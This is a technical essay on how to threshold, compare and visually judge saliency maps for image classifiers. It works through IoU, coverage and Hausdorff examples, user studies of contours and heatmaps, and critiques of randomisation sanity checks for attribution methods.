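Differences in concentration can have a large effect on smooth maps too. Take two round maps on a 224×224 image, both centred in the middle, whose values at distance r from the centre are:

a(r) = exp(−r²/(2σ²))

Two Gaussian saliency maps with the same centre have widths σ of 10 and 20 pixels. Both fall steadily with distance from the centre, so the pixels have the same rank order in both and the Spearman correlation is 1. The half-maximum contour of each map is a circle of radius σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ.

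| Rule | Radius for σ = 10 | Radius for σ = 20 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 11.8 | 23.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 21.9 | 35.9 | 0.37 |
| Top 10% of the area | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1 |
| 50% of the total | 11.8 | 23.5 | 0.25 |

The IoU is 0.25 at every fraction of the maximum, because the second radius is always twice the first. Equal-area contours coincide for any area, so they don't show that one map is spread over four times the area of the other. Both answers are valid, because the area rule tests whether the maps pick out the same places, while the half-maximum rule also tests whether they are equally concentrated.

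Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) also point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that a map's appearance can change greatly without any change in its ranking. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) uses a similar illustration, with four Gaussian maps that differ in centre and width.

When *Guided AbsoluteGrad* outlines the top 40% of values, two maps with the same centre get the same region, even if one is wider. The paper still rates the wider map lower because that map assigns more importance to pixels outside the object.

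### What a contour leaves out

The narrow Gaussian has a peak of 1 and sums to 628. Faint speckle averaging 0.1 over the whole image would add 5,018, or 89% of the new total. If no speck reaches half the maximum, the half-maximum contour is a neat circle around the peak and the rest of the image looks empty. In an integrated-gradients map, the part outside the contour would account for most of the change in the model's score.

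A contour enclosing 50% of the total saliency would reveal the problem. The peak supplies only 11% of the total, so the region would have to include specks all over the image. A researcher who prefers the half-maximum contour can report the share of the total inside it, which is about 7% here.

### Overlap at one level

For two regions S and T, the usual measures of overlap are IoU and Dice:

IoU = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

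Dice = 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|)

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it is never lower than IoU and always ranks individual pairs in the same order. The half-maximum regions of A and D have an IoU of 0.5 and a Dice score of 0.67.

IoU and Dice scores can rank methods differently when averaged over several images. If one method has IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images and another has 1 and 0.1, the second has the higher mean IoU (0.55 against 0.5) but the lower mean Dice score (0.59 against 0.67).

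Neither measure separates a difference in location from a difference in size. IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, and the two Gaussian maps reach this limit when thresholded at half the maximum. Their IoU of 0.25 is due entirely to the difference in size, so reporting the ratio of the areas alongside the IoU helps.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also notes that Dice is unstable when the highlighted areas are small. If two squares of 20×20 pixels are offset by one pixel, their Dice score is 0.95. For squares of 2×2 pixels, the same offset gives a score of 0.5.

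When both regions are empty, the two formulas give 0/0, so this case needs a separate rule. *AutoThreshold* adds a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator of each fraction, which makes the score 1. One variant in *From Formulas to Protocols* assigns 0 instead. If many maps have empty regions, the choice of rule can shift the average score considerably.

### Coverage in each direction

IoU gives the same score to a region that is too small and one that is too large. Boggust and colleagues separate these cases when they compare an attribution region S with an object mask G:

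Ground truth coverage = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |S ∩ G| / |S|

In machine learning, ground truth coverage is called recall and saliency coverage is called precision. If the object fills the first two pixels of a strip, a region with only the first pixel has a ground truth coverage of 0.5 and a saliency coverage of 1. A region with the first four pixels has a ground truth coverage of 1 and a saliency coverage of 0.5. Both regions have an IoU of 0.5.

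The three scores aren't independent, because 1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1. Dice is the harmonic mean of the two coverages.

Boggust and colleagues sort images by combining the scores with the model's prediction. High saliency coverage with low ground truth coverage means that the salient region lies mostly within the object but covers only part of it, such as a dog's face. The reverse pattern appears in a picture of a cab, where the region also includes the street. In a picture labelled "snowplow", the region matched the object closely but the model predicted "pickup", so high overlap doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

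For their ImageNet photographs, G was a bounding box, which usually contains some background. A region on that background would still raise both coverages. Their melanoma example used an outline of the lesion, which avoids most of this problem.

Zhao and colleagues turned the coverages into categories for an experiment on how people read such overlays. A map overestimates the object if its ground truth coverage is at least 0.75 and its saliency coverage is at most 0.25. It underestimates the object if its ground truth coverage is at most 0.25 and its saliency coverage is at least 0.75. The formula above implies that no map in either category can have an IoU over 0.25.

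The coverages can also compare two attribution maps when neither is the ground truth, and they show whether one region contains the other. At half the maximum, the narrow Gaussian's region lies completely inside the wide one (coverage 1), while only a quarter of the wide region lies inside the narrow one (coverage 0.25).

### IoU as a curve over levels

Instead of choosing one level, we can calculate IoU at many levels and plot the result. For A and D, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve is:

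| Level t | Pixels in A's region | Pixels in D's region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 to 0.03 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| above 0.03 to 0.17 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| above 0.17 to 0.25 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| above 0.25 to 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| above 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average over all levels is 0.83, and the half-maximum score of 0.5 is the worst point on the curve. The average is 0.19 for A and B, and 0.03 for A and C.

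*From Formulas to Protocols* warns that papers use one name for several summaries of a curve of overlap against threshold, including the score at a fixed threshold, the mean and the maximum. The maximum is useless for comparing two attribution maps if the thresholds start at 0, because both regions then cover the whole image and their IoU is 1.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) tested how much the threshold level matters. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 to tell melanoma from other skin lesions and made maps of 500 images with seven attribution methods. Aksoy measured each map's IoU with an outline of the lesion at 19 threshold levels from 0.05 to 0.95, then calculated the area under the curve of IoU against level. XRAI, which rates regions instead of pixels, scored highest.

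| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
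| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a level of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, so a paper that used only one level could reach a conclusion about LIME that depends on that choice. LIME's score is the same at all three levels, which suggests that its maps had only two values and every level selected the same region.

Some of Aksoy's other claims are too strong. Aksoy reports that the choice of level can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but this figure compares a method's IoU at one level with the same method's area under the curve, which doesn't measure a change in rank. Aksoy's example is plain integrated gradients, which ranks last at all three levels.

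The levels span a range of 0.9, and Aksoy doesn't divide the area by it, so a constant IoU of 0.157 gives an area of 0.141. This accounts for the whole 10% difference that the paper reports for LIME at every level. Dividing by 0.9 would not change the order of the methods.

The area depends on how the values are spread between 0 and 1, although Aksoy calls it "threshold-free". Strips A and D rank the pixels identically, but against a mask of the first two pixels, A has an average IoU of 0.69 and D has 0.62. They would score the same if each threshold were set to keep a given share of the pixels.

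Object size can also affect the score. Grad-CAM's area under the curve was 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones, while Blur integrated gradients scored 0.096 for both. The small lesions covered at most 7% of the image. A coarse map can highlight a much larger region than that, which limits its IoU even if the region is in the right place.

The best level can also depend on how we summarise the scores. *Affordance2Action* (2026) predicts heatmaps of the parts of a scene that a robot could use for a task. These aren't attribution maps, but the thresholding works in the same way. Of the six levels reported, 0.1 gave the highest average IoU per image with the true region (28.5%, compared with 15.8% at 0.9), but 0.2 was best when the paper pooled the pixels of all images.

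### Precision and recall over many levels

A precision-recall curve plots the two coverages against each other as the level changes. Truong and colleagues used such curves to compare two kinds of map for 720 pictures in six categories. One kind came from TranSalNet, a network that predicts gaze. The other showed the areas that helped a network match people's judgments of how similar two pictures are.

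They set the target region to the top 40%, 30%, 20% or 10% of pixels in the similarity map and varied the gaze map's threshold across its percentiles. With the top 40% as the target and a high gaze threshold, precision was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most categories and higher for animals. Unrelated maps would average 0.4. For fruit, precision was highest below the strictest threshold, so the gaze map's brightest pixels were not the most likely to fall in the target region.

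Truong and colleagues also calculated the relative risk, which is the chance that a pixel inside the gaze region belongs to the similarity region, divided by the same chance for a pixel outside the gaze region. With a network trained on the image collection Ecoset, the average relative risk was 13.0 for the top 5% of pixels, 8.4 for the top 10% and 6.9 for the top 15%.

The regions can overlap more as they grow even though the relative risk falls. For a single image, a relative risk of 13.0 at 5% corresponds to an overlap of 41%, and one of 6.9 at 15% to 55%. The ratio becomes infinite when the regions are identical, so a few close matches can dominate an average. At 5%, the standard deviation was 22.1, well above the mean.

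### Distance between two curves

The measures so far count pixels. We can also measure how far apart the contour lines are. For two sets of points P and Q along the curves, *Rapid and robust endoscopic content area estimation* (2022) defines the Hausdorff distance in two steps:

h(P, Q) = the largest distance from any point of P to its nearest point in Q

H(P, Q) = the larger of h(P, Q) and h(Q, P)

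The mean distance uses the average distance in each direction instead of the largest, then averages the two results. For the half-maximum contours of the two Gaussian maps, both distances are 11.8 pixels.

Distances in pixels depend on the size of the image. The endoscopy paper rescales them to an image of 1080×1920 pixels, using the ratio of the diagonals, and counts a distance above 15 pixels as a miss and one above 25 as a bad miss. On a 224×224 image, these limits correspond to 2.2 and 3.6 pixels. They suit the sharp edge of an endoscope's view but would be very strict for an enlarged Grad-CAM map.

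The table compares a filled disc of radius 20 pixels with six other regions. Distances are in pixels and include the edges of holes.

| Other region | IoU | Mean distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disc moved by 5 pixels | 0.73 | 3.2 | 5 |
| The disc with a central hole of radius 10 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 10 |
| The disc with a central hole of radius 3 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 17 |
| The disc split in two by a gap of 1 pixel | 0.97 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
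| The disc and one stray pixel 80 pixels away | 0.999 | 1.2 | 80 |
| Everything except the disc | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IoU changes little when a region gains a small hole, splits in two or gains a stray pixel. The Hausdorff distance changes a lot in all three cases, and one stray pixel can determine its value. A smaller central hole even gives a larger Hausdorff distance than a larger one, because its edge is further from the region's outer edge. The mean distance is less sensitive to a stray pixel, but it gives similar values for quite different changes.

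Software that traces only the outermost contour would miss both holes and give a distance of 0. The last row shows a different problem, which is that a contour doesn't record which side has the higher values. A bright disc on a dark background and a dark disc on a bright one can have the same contour, even though their regions don't overlap.

No single score in the table covers all these cases. A researcher can easily add a count of separate pieces and holes, which directly reveals the split and the island. If tiny islands are only noise, the researcher can remove pieces below a stated size before measuring the distance.

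### Contours at fixed multiples of the uniform density

Most rules set the contour level separately for each image, so the same line can mean different things on two images. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, propose a common scale for maps of where people look. They convert each map to a density and compare it with the uniform density, which spreads the total evenly over the image. They draw a thick line at the uniform density and thinner lines at each fourfold step above it (4, 16, 64 times and so on) and below it (a quarter, a sixteenth and so on).

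For a map without negative values, the ratio to the uniform density is simply a pixel's value divided by the map's mean. The narrow Gaussian peaks at 80 times the uniform density and the wide one at 20 times. Their contours then have these radii, in pixels:

| Multiple of the uniform density | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thick line) | 29.6 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 35.9 |
| 16 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
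| 64 | 6.7 | none |

The extra line shows that the first map is more concentrated. The scale also shows the speckle, which the half-maximum contour did not. With speckle added, the narrow peak reaches only 9.8 times the uniform density, so the lines at 16 and 64 times disappear.

Agrawal and colleagues combine the lines with a heatmap whose colour depends on the same ratio d, using the formula 20 × (1 − exp(−d/20)). Nearly uniform maps look pale, and colour saturates at high peaks. They argue that heatmaps scaled to each image make weak patterns look strong, and that contours at fixed quantiles do the same in nearly uniform maps and hide secondary peaks in concentrated ones. They support this with example images but do not test how viewers read them.

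The method needs some care with attribution maps. The densities of Agrawal and colleagues can include a small uniform component, which keeps them above 0. A Grad-CAM map has exact zeros, and lines for ever lower densities would crowd around them, so it makes sense to draw only lines at or above the uniform density. Dividing by the mean also hides differences in overall magnitude between images, as does any method that scales each image separately.

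### A contour as the explanation

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, avoid choosing a level by making the contour itself the explanation. They look for a small region that is enough for the network to recognise the image, in four steps:

1. Start with a circle and describe its edge by a centre and a radius that varies with the angle. With their usual settings, this takes 13 numbers, compared with 50,176 for a mask of 224×224 pixels.
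2. Make one copy of the image with everything outside the curve blurred and another with everything inside it blurred.
3. Compare the network's internal description of each copy with that of the original. The first copy should stay close to the original, and the second should move away from it.
4. Adjust the 13 numbers to improve both results, with penalties for a large area and a wavy edge, and repeat.

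The curve always encloses one region, and a straight line from the centre to any point of the region stays inside it. The method can't represent holes or deep indentations, and it handles elongated objects poorly. Karimzadeh and colleagues also describe a version with several curves for images with several objects. They ran one search from nine starting points, and all nine runs ended on the same object. Part of this stability comes from the limited set of shapes, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrestricted masks would be.

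The test used 100 single-object images from ImageNet and 100 images of everyday scenes from COCO. The networks were a ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The main score was relevance mass, the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the annotated object.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DINO | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
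| Extremal contour | 0.779 | 0.814 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Smooth mask | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.514 | 0.538 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.418 | 0.485 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.626 | 0.584 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The smooth mask, an earlier method, also searches for a region that preserves the prediction, but it adjusts a whole mask. The contour does better in three of the four columns, but the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four.

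The larger lead over the gradient methods is partly a result of the measure. For a map that is 1 inside a curve and 0 outside, relevance mass is the same as saliency coverage, so a small region anywhere inside the object gets a perfect score. Faint speckle across the background lowers a gradient map's score, even if the map's peak is inside the object. Thresholding the gradient maps to the same area would make the comparison fairer.

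Relevance rank is less affected by speckle. It is the share of the top k pixels that lie inside the object, where k is the object's size in pixels. On COCO with DINO, the contour scored 0.481 and both gradient methods scored 0.492, although Karimzadeh and colleagues mark the contour's score as the best. On ImageNet, the smooth mask and both gradient methods scored higher than the contour with either network.

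The evidence that the contours reflect the model's reasoning is weak. For ImageNet with DINO, the faithfulness correlation is 0.045 in the main results but −0.033 in the appendix for the same test, with a confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051 for the appendix value. The paper's claim of a positive correlation therefore has little support. The method also takes about 8.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM++.

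Karimzadeh and colleagues can also fix the area in advance and repeat the search with areas from 10% to 70% of the image. The resulting curves look like a contour map, but they aren't the level sets of any single map. The procedure doesn't require smaller regions to lie inside larger ones, so the curves may cross.

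## Judging maps by eye: what experiments with contours, heatmaps and randomised models found

Papers about saliency maps usually show a few maps side by side and leave readers to judge how similar they are. That judgement depends on how the maps are drawn. Readers can also miss a large change in the network, because a trained network and one with random weights sometimes produce maps that look the same.

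### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of how saliency maps are drawn on 90 people in three equal groups. One group saw the maps as binary masks, which show only the parts of the picture where saliency is above a threshold. Another saw five contour lines at equally spaced levels, and the third saw heatmaps. Forty-nine participants came from the online platform Prolific, and 41 were college students.

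Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with one object outlined, next to nine drawings of the same saliency map. The drawings differed only in the threshold of a mask, the lowest level of a set of contours, or the two values at which a heatmap's colour scale started and ended. Participants selected every drawing that captured the object faithfully, which could be all nine or none. They were instructed to consider whether the highlighted regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it and included its most characteristic parts.

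The maps came from Grad-CAM applied to a ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues chose imperfect maps on purpose, because they expected the way a map is drawn to matter most in doubtful cases. A third of the maps overestimated the object, a third underestimated it, and a third overlapped it partly. In the last group, both coverages were between 0.35 and 0.65, so the IoU could not exceed about 0.48.

| Drawing | Extra approvals (out of nine) for a rise of 1 in IoU | Average approvals of maps that overestimate the object |
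|---|---|---|
| Contours | 8.53 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 7.96 | 3.90 |
| Binary mask | 4.36 | 2.63 |

A slope of 8.53 means that raising the IoU by 0.1 adds about 0.85 approvals. With masks, the same rise adds 0.44. The slopes differed significantly across the types of drawing (p = 0.0009), but not between contours and heatmaps. Each slope has a margin of ±1.67. If that is a 95% margin, the true difference between the contour and heatmap slopes could be anywhere from about −1.8 to 2.9, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two work equally well.

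Zhao and colleagues conclude that viewers use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps, for example to disregard faint areas. One participant approved six heatmaps of a polar bear map and ignored the dim regions around the animal. Another approved only three masks of the same map, in which the upper and lower body often appeared as separate pieces.

The design may also have contributed to the gap. A new threshold changes the entire outline of a mask, while contour drawings with different lowest levels all have lines around the same peak. Nine masks may therefore look less alike than nine contour drawings, so fewer can be acceptable at once. Counting approvals doesn't distinguish this explanation from a better use of detail. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a participant who approves everything scores nine.

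Participants were more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They approved 3.59 of nine drawings on average when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. Viewers' judgments of two maps can therefore differ clearly even when the maps have the same IoU.

Zhao and colleagues also measured each map's complexity by its entropy, which is low when the map has a concentrated, high-contrast bright region. When they analysed each drawing separately, higher entropy significantly lowered the chance of approval for both masks and contours. When they analysed approvals per trial, the overall effect of entropy was −0.48 with a margin of ±0.80, so that result alone doesn't rule out zero. Objects with more complicated outlines received more approvals, although the researchers had expected simple shapes to be easier to judge.

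### The lowest level drawn

Zhao and colleagues also analysed which settings participants approved. For maps that underestimated the object, participants preferred a low threshold or a low first contour. They preferred a higher level for maps that partly overlapped the object, and the highest level for maps that overestimated it. Raising the lowest level hides the outer part of a map, which makes an oversized region look smaller. Heatmaps showed the same pattern, and the value at which the colours started had the strongest effect.

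An author who sets the contour level separately for each panel can therefore make very different maps look alike. For example, the half-maximum contour of the narrow Gaussian map in the previous section is a circle with a radius of 11.8 pixels. Drawing the wide map's contour at 84% of its maximum gives the same circle, which raises the IoU of the two regions from 0.25 to 1 without changing either map.

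Contours seemed to take more effort than heatmaps. On a standard workload questionnaire, the contour group's ratings averaged 5.60 and the heatmap group's 4.97. Each average has a margin of ±0.47, so the ranges overlap, but Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier study also found slower work with stepped displays than with continuous ones. Contours have the practical advantage of leaving most of the photograph visible.

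The results apply to Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth and coarse. Contours drawn on a noisy gradient map would form many tiny closed curves, which could make them much harder to read. The participants had little or unknown experience with AI, and specialists may read the maps differently.

Most importantly, the participants compared a map with an object, not with another map. The effect of the lowest level probably carries over to pairs of maps, because that level changes the region viewers see. The preference for maps that cover too much may not carry over, because neither map in a pair is a target that the other should cover.

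### Measures as a stand-in for the eye

Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, asked people to judge how similar maps were, but the maps were predictions of gaze, not attributions. Each of 400 photographs had seven predictions, six from gaze models and one that was the average fixation map of the whole collection. Pairing the predictions gave 21 questions per photograph, or 8,400 in all. Each question showed the photograph, its true fixation map and two predictions, and asked which prediction was more similar to the fixation map. Sixteen people answered every question.

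At least ten of the 16 people chose the same map on 79.5% of the questions. Random guessing would have produced that level of agreement on 45%, so people agreed far more than by chance, but not on every pair. Xia and colleagues found that ambiguous answers mostly occurred when both predictions were poor.

Xia and colleagues then checked how often each of ten measures matched the majority's choice of map, giving more weight to questions with a clear majority. Shuffled AUC did best, at 72.8%. A symmetric version of KL divergence did worst, at 42.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They also report the scores for a test set of 50 photographs.

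| Measure | Agreement with the majority | Needs fixation points |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled AUC | 71.6% | yes |
| Resampled AUC, another version corrected for centre bias | 67.3% | yes |
| Share of the map's total at fixated points | 63.9% | yes |
| NSS | 57.9% | yes |
| AUC | 56.5% | yes |
| Pearson correlation | 55.9% | no |
| Information gain | 52.8% | no |
| SIM | 50.9% | no |
| KL divergence | 48.1% | no |
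| EMD | 47.9% | no |

The five best measures all need fixation points, which attribution maps don't have. None of the measures that can directly compare two attribution maps agreed with people on more than 56% of the weighted questions. A higher Pearson correlation or SIM therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the maps more alike.

Part of the ranking may be due to the experiment's design. The average fixation map is bright in the middle whatever the photograph shows. It appears in six of the 21 pairs, and people usually preferred the other map. A measure that doesn't correct for centre bias may score the average map higher, which would help to explain why shuffled AUC did so much better than ordinary AUC.

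The display could also matter. Xia and colleagues showed grey maps after histogram equalisation, which spreads the values so that every shade occurs about equally often. This makes faint differences visible but preserves little except the rank order of the pixels. SIM and EMD use the original values, which participants could hardly see. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had used a rainbow colour scale without equalisation. They abandoned it partly because distances between its colours don't match the differences people perceive.

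Participants most often said they had decided by the overlap of the brightest and darkest areas. They also considered how compact the bright areas were, whether the background was clean, and the number and shape of the regions. When unsure, they looked at the photograph, which none of the ten measures takes as input, to see which objects each map highlighted.

Xia and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the judgements. After training on judgements for 250 other photographs, it reached 88.8% accuracy on the same 50. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test included one very easy pair per photograph, the true fixation map against random noise. The training judgements came from only 16 viewers, 15 of them men and all aged 21 to 24, who looked at equalised gaze maps. The network would need a new test before use on attribution heatmaps.

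Low agreement with viewers doesn't make a measure wrong. Xia and colleagues say such a measure can complement visual comparison. An experiment with randomised networks also suggests that viewers may overlook a difference that matters.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran their randomisation test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, in four steps:

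1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Continue downwards block by block, in 17 stages, until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, compare the new map with the original by eye and by four measures: Spearman correlation with signs, Spearman correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG correlation.

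Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the rest, and repeated the work on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, so the researchers count these two methods as passing.

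After several blocks were randomised, the signed Spearman correlation for integrated gradients had fallen to about zero. But the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the other three measures remained high.

For example, if randomisation changed the five-pixel strip A from (6, 3, 1, 0, 0) to (−6, 3, −1, 0, 0), the first pixel would go from being the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it. A heatmap of absolute values would look exactly the same. The Spearman correlation of absolute values would be 1, but the signed Spearman correlation would be −0.37.

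In this experiment, the researchers compared the maps by eye themselves rather than asking participants to do so. The experiment therefore shows that visually similar maps can have unrelated signs, but it doesn't measure how often viewers would be misled. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes the same conflict between visual and numerical comparisons, and adds that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

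The choice of measure also affects how Grad-CAM is judged. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had the highest SSIM scores for Inception v3, so a researcher who used only SSIM would have placed Grad-CAM with the methods that fail. This may be a fault of the measure, because SSIM gives high scores to flat areas.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the false labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated-gradients maps of a handwritten 0 still showed the digit clearly, although many of the attributions had changed sign. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

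The same could happen in medicine. Adebayo and colleagues used guided backpropagation to make two saliency maps of a hand X-ray, one from a network trained to estimate children's bone age and one from a fully randomised copy of that network. The maps were virtually indistinguishable.

They partly explain this using a network with a single 3×3 filter. The filter produces one number at each position, and the network sets negative numbers to 0 and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. A clear outline of the object is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects anything the network has learned.

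The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar effect in the bird example. SmoothGrad's map changed enough to pass the test, but it turned into a noisy edge image instead of pure noise.

### Does a low score reward noise?

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should affect its maps, but they object to ranking attribution methods by the size of the change. Their doubts began when two tests on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set gave conflicting results. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients because their maps changed less. But they did much better in an occlusion test, which replaced up to 30 of the highest-rated patches with blurred copies and measured the fall in the network's score.

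The conflict alone doesn't show which test is flawed. Binder and colleagues rely mainly on a mathematical argument, and they admit that the occlusion test also has weaknesses, since partly blurred images are implausible and altering the images in other ways would give different results.

Consider the same small patch in the original map A and the randomised map B. SSIM multiplies a comparison of the patches' means by a comparison of their patterns, which depends on their covariance. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is 0. The score is then at most:

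C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches and C₂ is SSIM's small constant. Noise unrelated to the image or the network has an expected covariance of 0, so it gets the lowest possible score. In a randomisation test, low similarity counts as success, so an attribution method that returned random numbers would do extremely well.

The proof rests on premises that real maps don't always meet:

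- **The covariance isn't negative.** Without this premise, the absolute score reaches exactly 0 at a covariance of −C₂/2, which is so close to 0 that noise remains almost unbeatable. Plain SSIM, which keeps its sign, can fall much further. Two patches with equal means, equal variances and opposite patterns score close to −1, so reversed patterns would beat noise.
- **The variances are fixed.** The proof changes only the covariance. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, unrelated noise scores at most 0.04 if the values in both patches have a standard deviation of 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the limit is 0.82, and noise with equal means reaches it. Faint noise therefore gets a high score, for example when one extreme pixel compresses the rest of the map.
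- **The means are fixed.** If they can change, noise isn't the only route to a low score. A patch with a mean of 0.5 and an identical pattern with a mean of 0 have an SSIM of about 0.0004, because the comparison of means brings the product down.
- **The expected covariance can stand in for the measured one.** In a window of 5×5 pixels, two unrelated noise patches typically have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction. The absolute score of a single window is thus usually above the theoretical minimum. If the software averages signed scores over many windows, these deviations largely cancel.

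The theorem therefore doesn't show that noisier maps always do better on the test, but the practical problem arises anyway. Suppose that patches from the trained and the randomised network have equal means, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Their SSIM is about 0.8 if the constants are negligible. Now add independent noise with a variance of 1 to both maps. Both variances double while the covariance stays the same, so SSIM drops to about 0.4. The attribution method appears more sensitive to the network's weights, although only the noise has changed.

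Switching measures doesn't solve this. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for MSE after dividing each map by the root of its second moment. This MSE is 2 for unrelated maps with means near 0, and it was close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients after randomisation. This could mean that the maps changed completely or that they were mostly noise to begin with.

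A simple control can help to tell these cases apart. The researcher adds slight, independent noise to two copies of the image, makes a map from each with the same trained network, and compares the maps. If their similarity is already near zero, a low score after randomisation provides little evidence about the weights. Noise isn't the whole explanation, though, because most of the gap between methods remained when Hedström and colleagues averaged out the noise.

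### Structure that a faithful map should keep

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers should leave part of a good map unchanged. In a network g(φ(x)), the lower part φ keeps its trained weights and the upper part g becomes random. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, that pixel can't affect the output whatever g does. A faithful map should give it a value near 0 both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

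They illustrate this with VGG-16, whose weights they randomised above layer 12. LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and gave little importance to a lake's surface and to grass. The output of layer 12 already responded little to these uniform areas.

Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least K times as large as every input in the other. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. When the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most:

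P = (1/π) arctan(√(n_small / n_large) / K)

This is about 3% when the two groups are the same size and K = 10, and 9% when there are nine times as many small inputs as large ones. The regions that activate the lower layers most strongly will therefore usually contribute most to the output, even if the layers above are random. Binder and colleagues prove this only for one neuron, and for whole networks they rely on examples.

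Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, many of the 1,000 class scores stayed close to their old values. The LRP maps also barely changed, which is correct because the network's behaviour had not changed much.

These arguments are strongest when only some layers are randomised. Once every layer is random, no trained lower layers remain to preserve the structure, so the arguments don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same at that stage. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both show one.

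The choice of images can also affect the result. When each picture has one object in the middle, maps from any network may fall on that object. A reformulated test combined several objects in one image, so that the evidence for different classes lay in different places. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), guided backpropagation passed this version. It may therefore fail the original test partly because the task limits how much its maps can change.

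### Repairs and recent results

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test, first in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and then in a longer article. One is the comparison of averaged maps described earlier. The other, Efficient MPRT, replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is randomised, on the view that an explanation should be less orderly once the network has lost what it learned. Hedström and colleagues report that both are more reliable than the original.

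Measuring complexity avoids the problems of SSIM but ignores position. Entropy, a common measure of complexity, is 1.3 bits for both strip A and its mirror image, strip C, when we treat each strip's values as shares of a total. If randomisation turned A into C, the peak would move to the opposite end but complexity would not rise. A map that is already noisy also has little room to become more complex. The two versions therefore measure different things, and a researcher may need both.

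Binder and colleagues suggest other fixes, such as comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They concede that these are hard to define for every architecture. Another option is to randomise from the bottom up, which destroys the strong early signals first.

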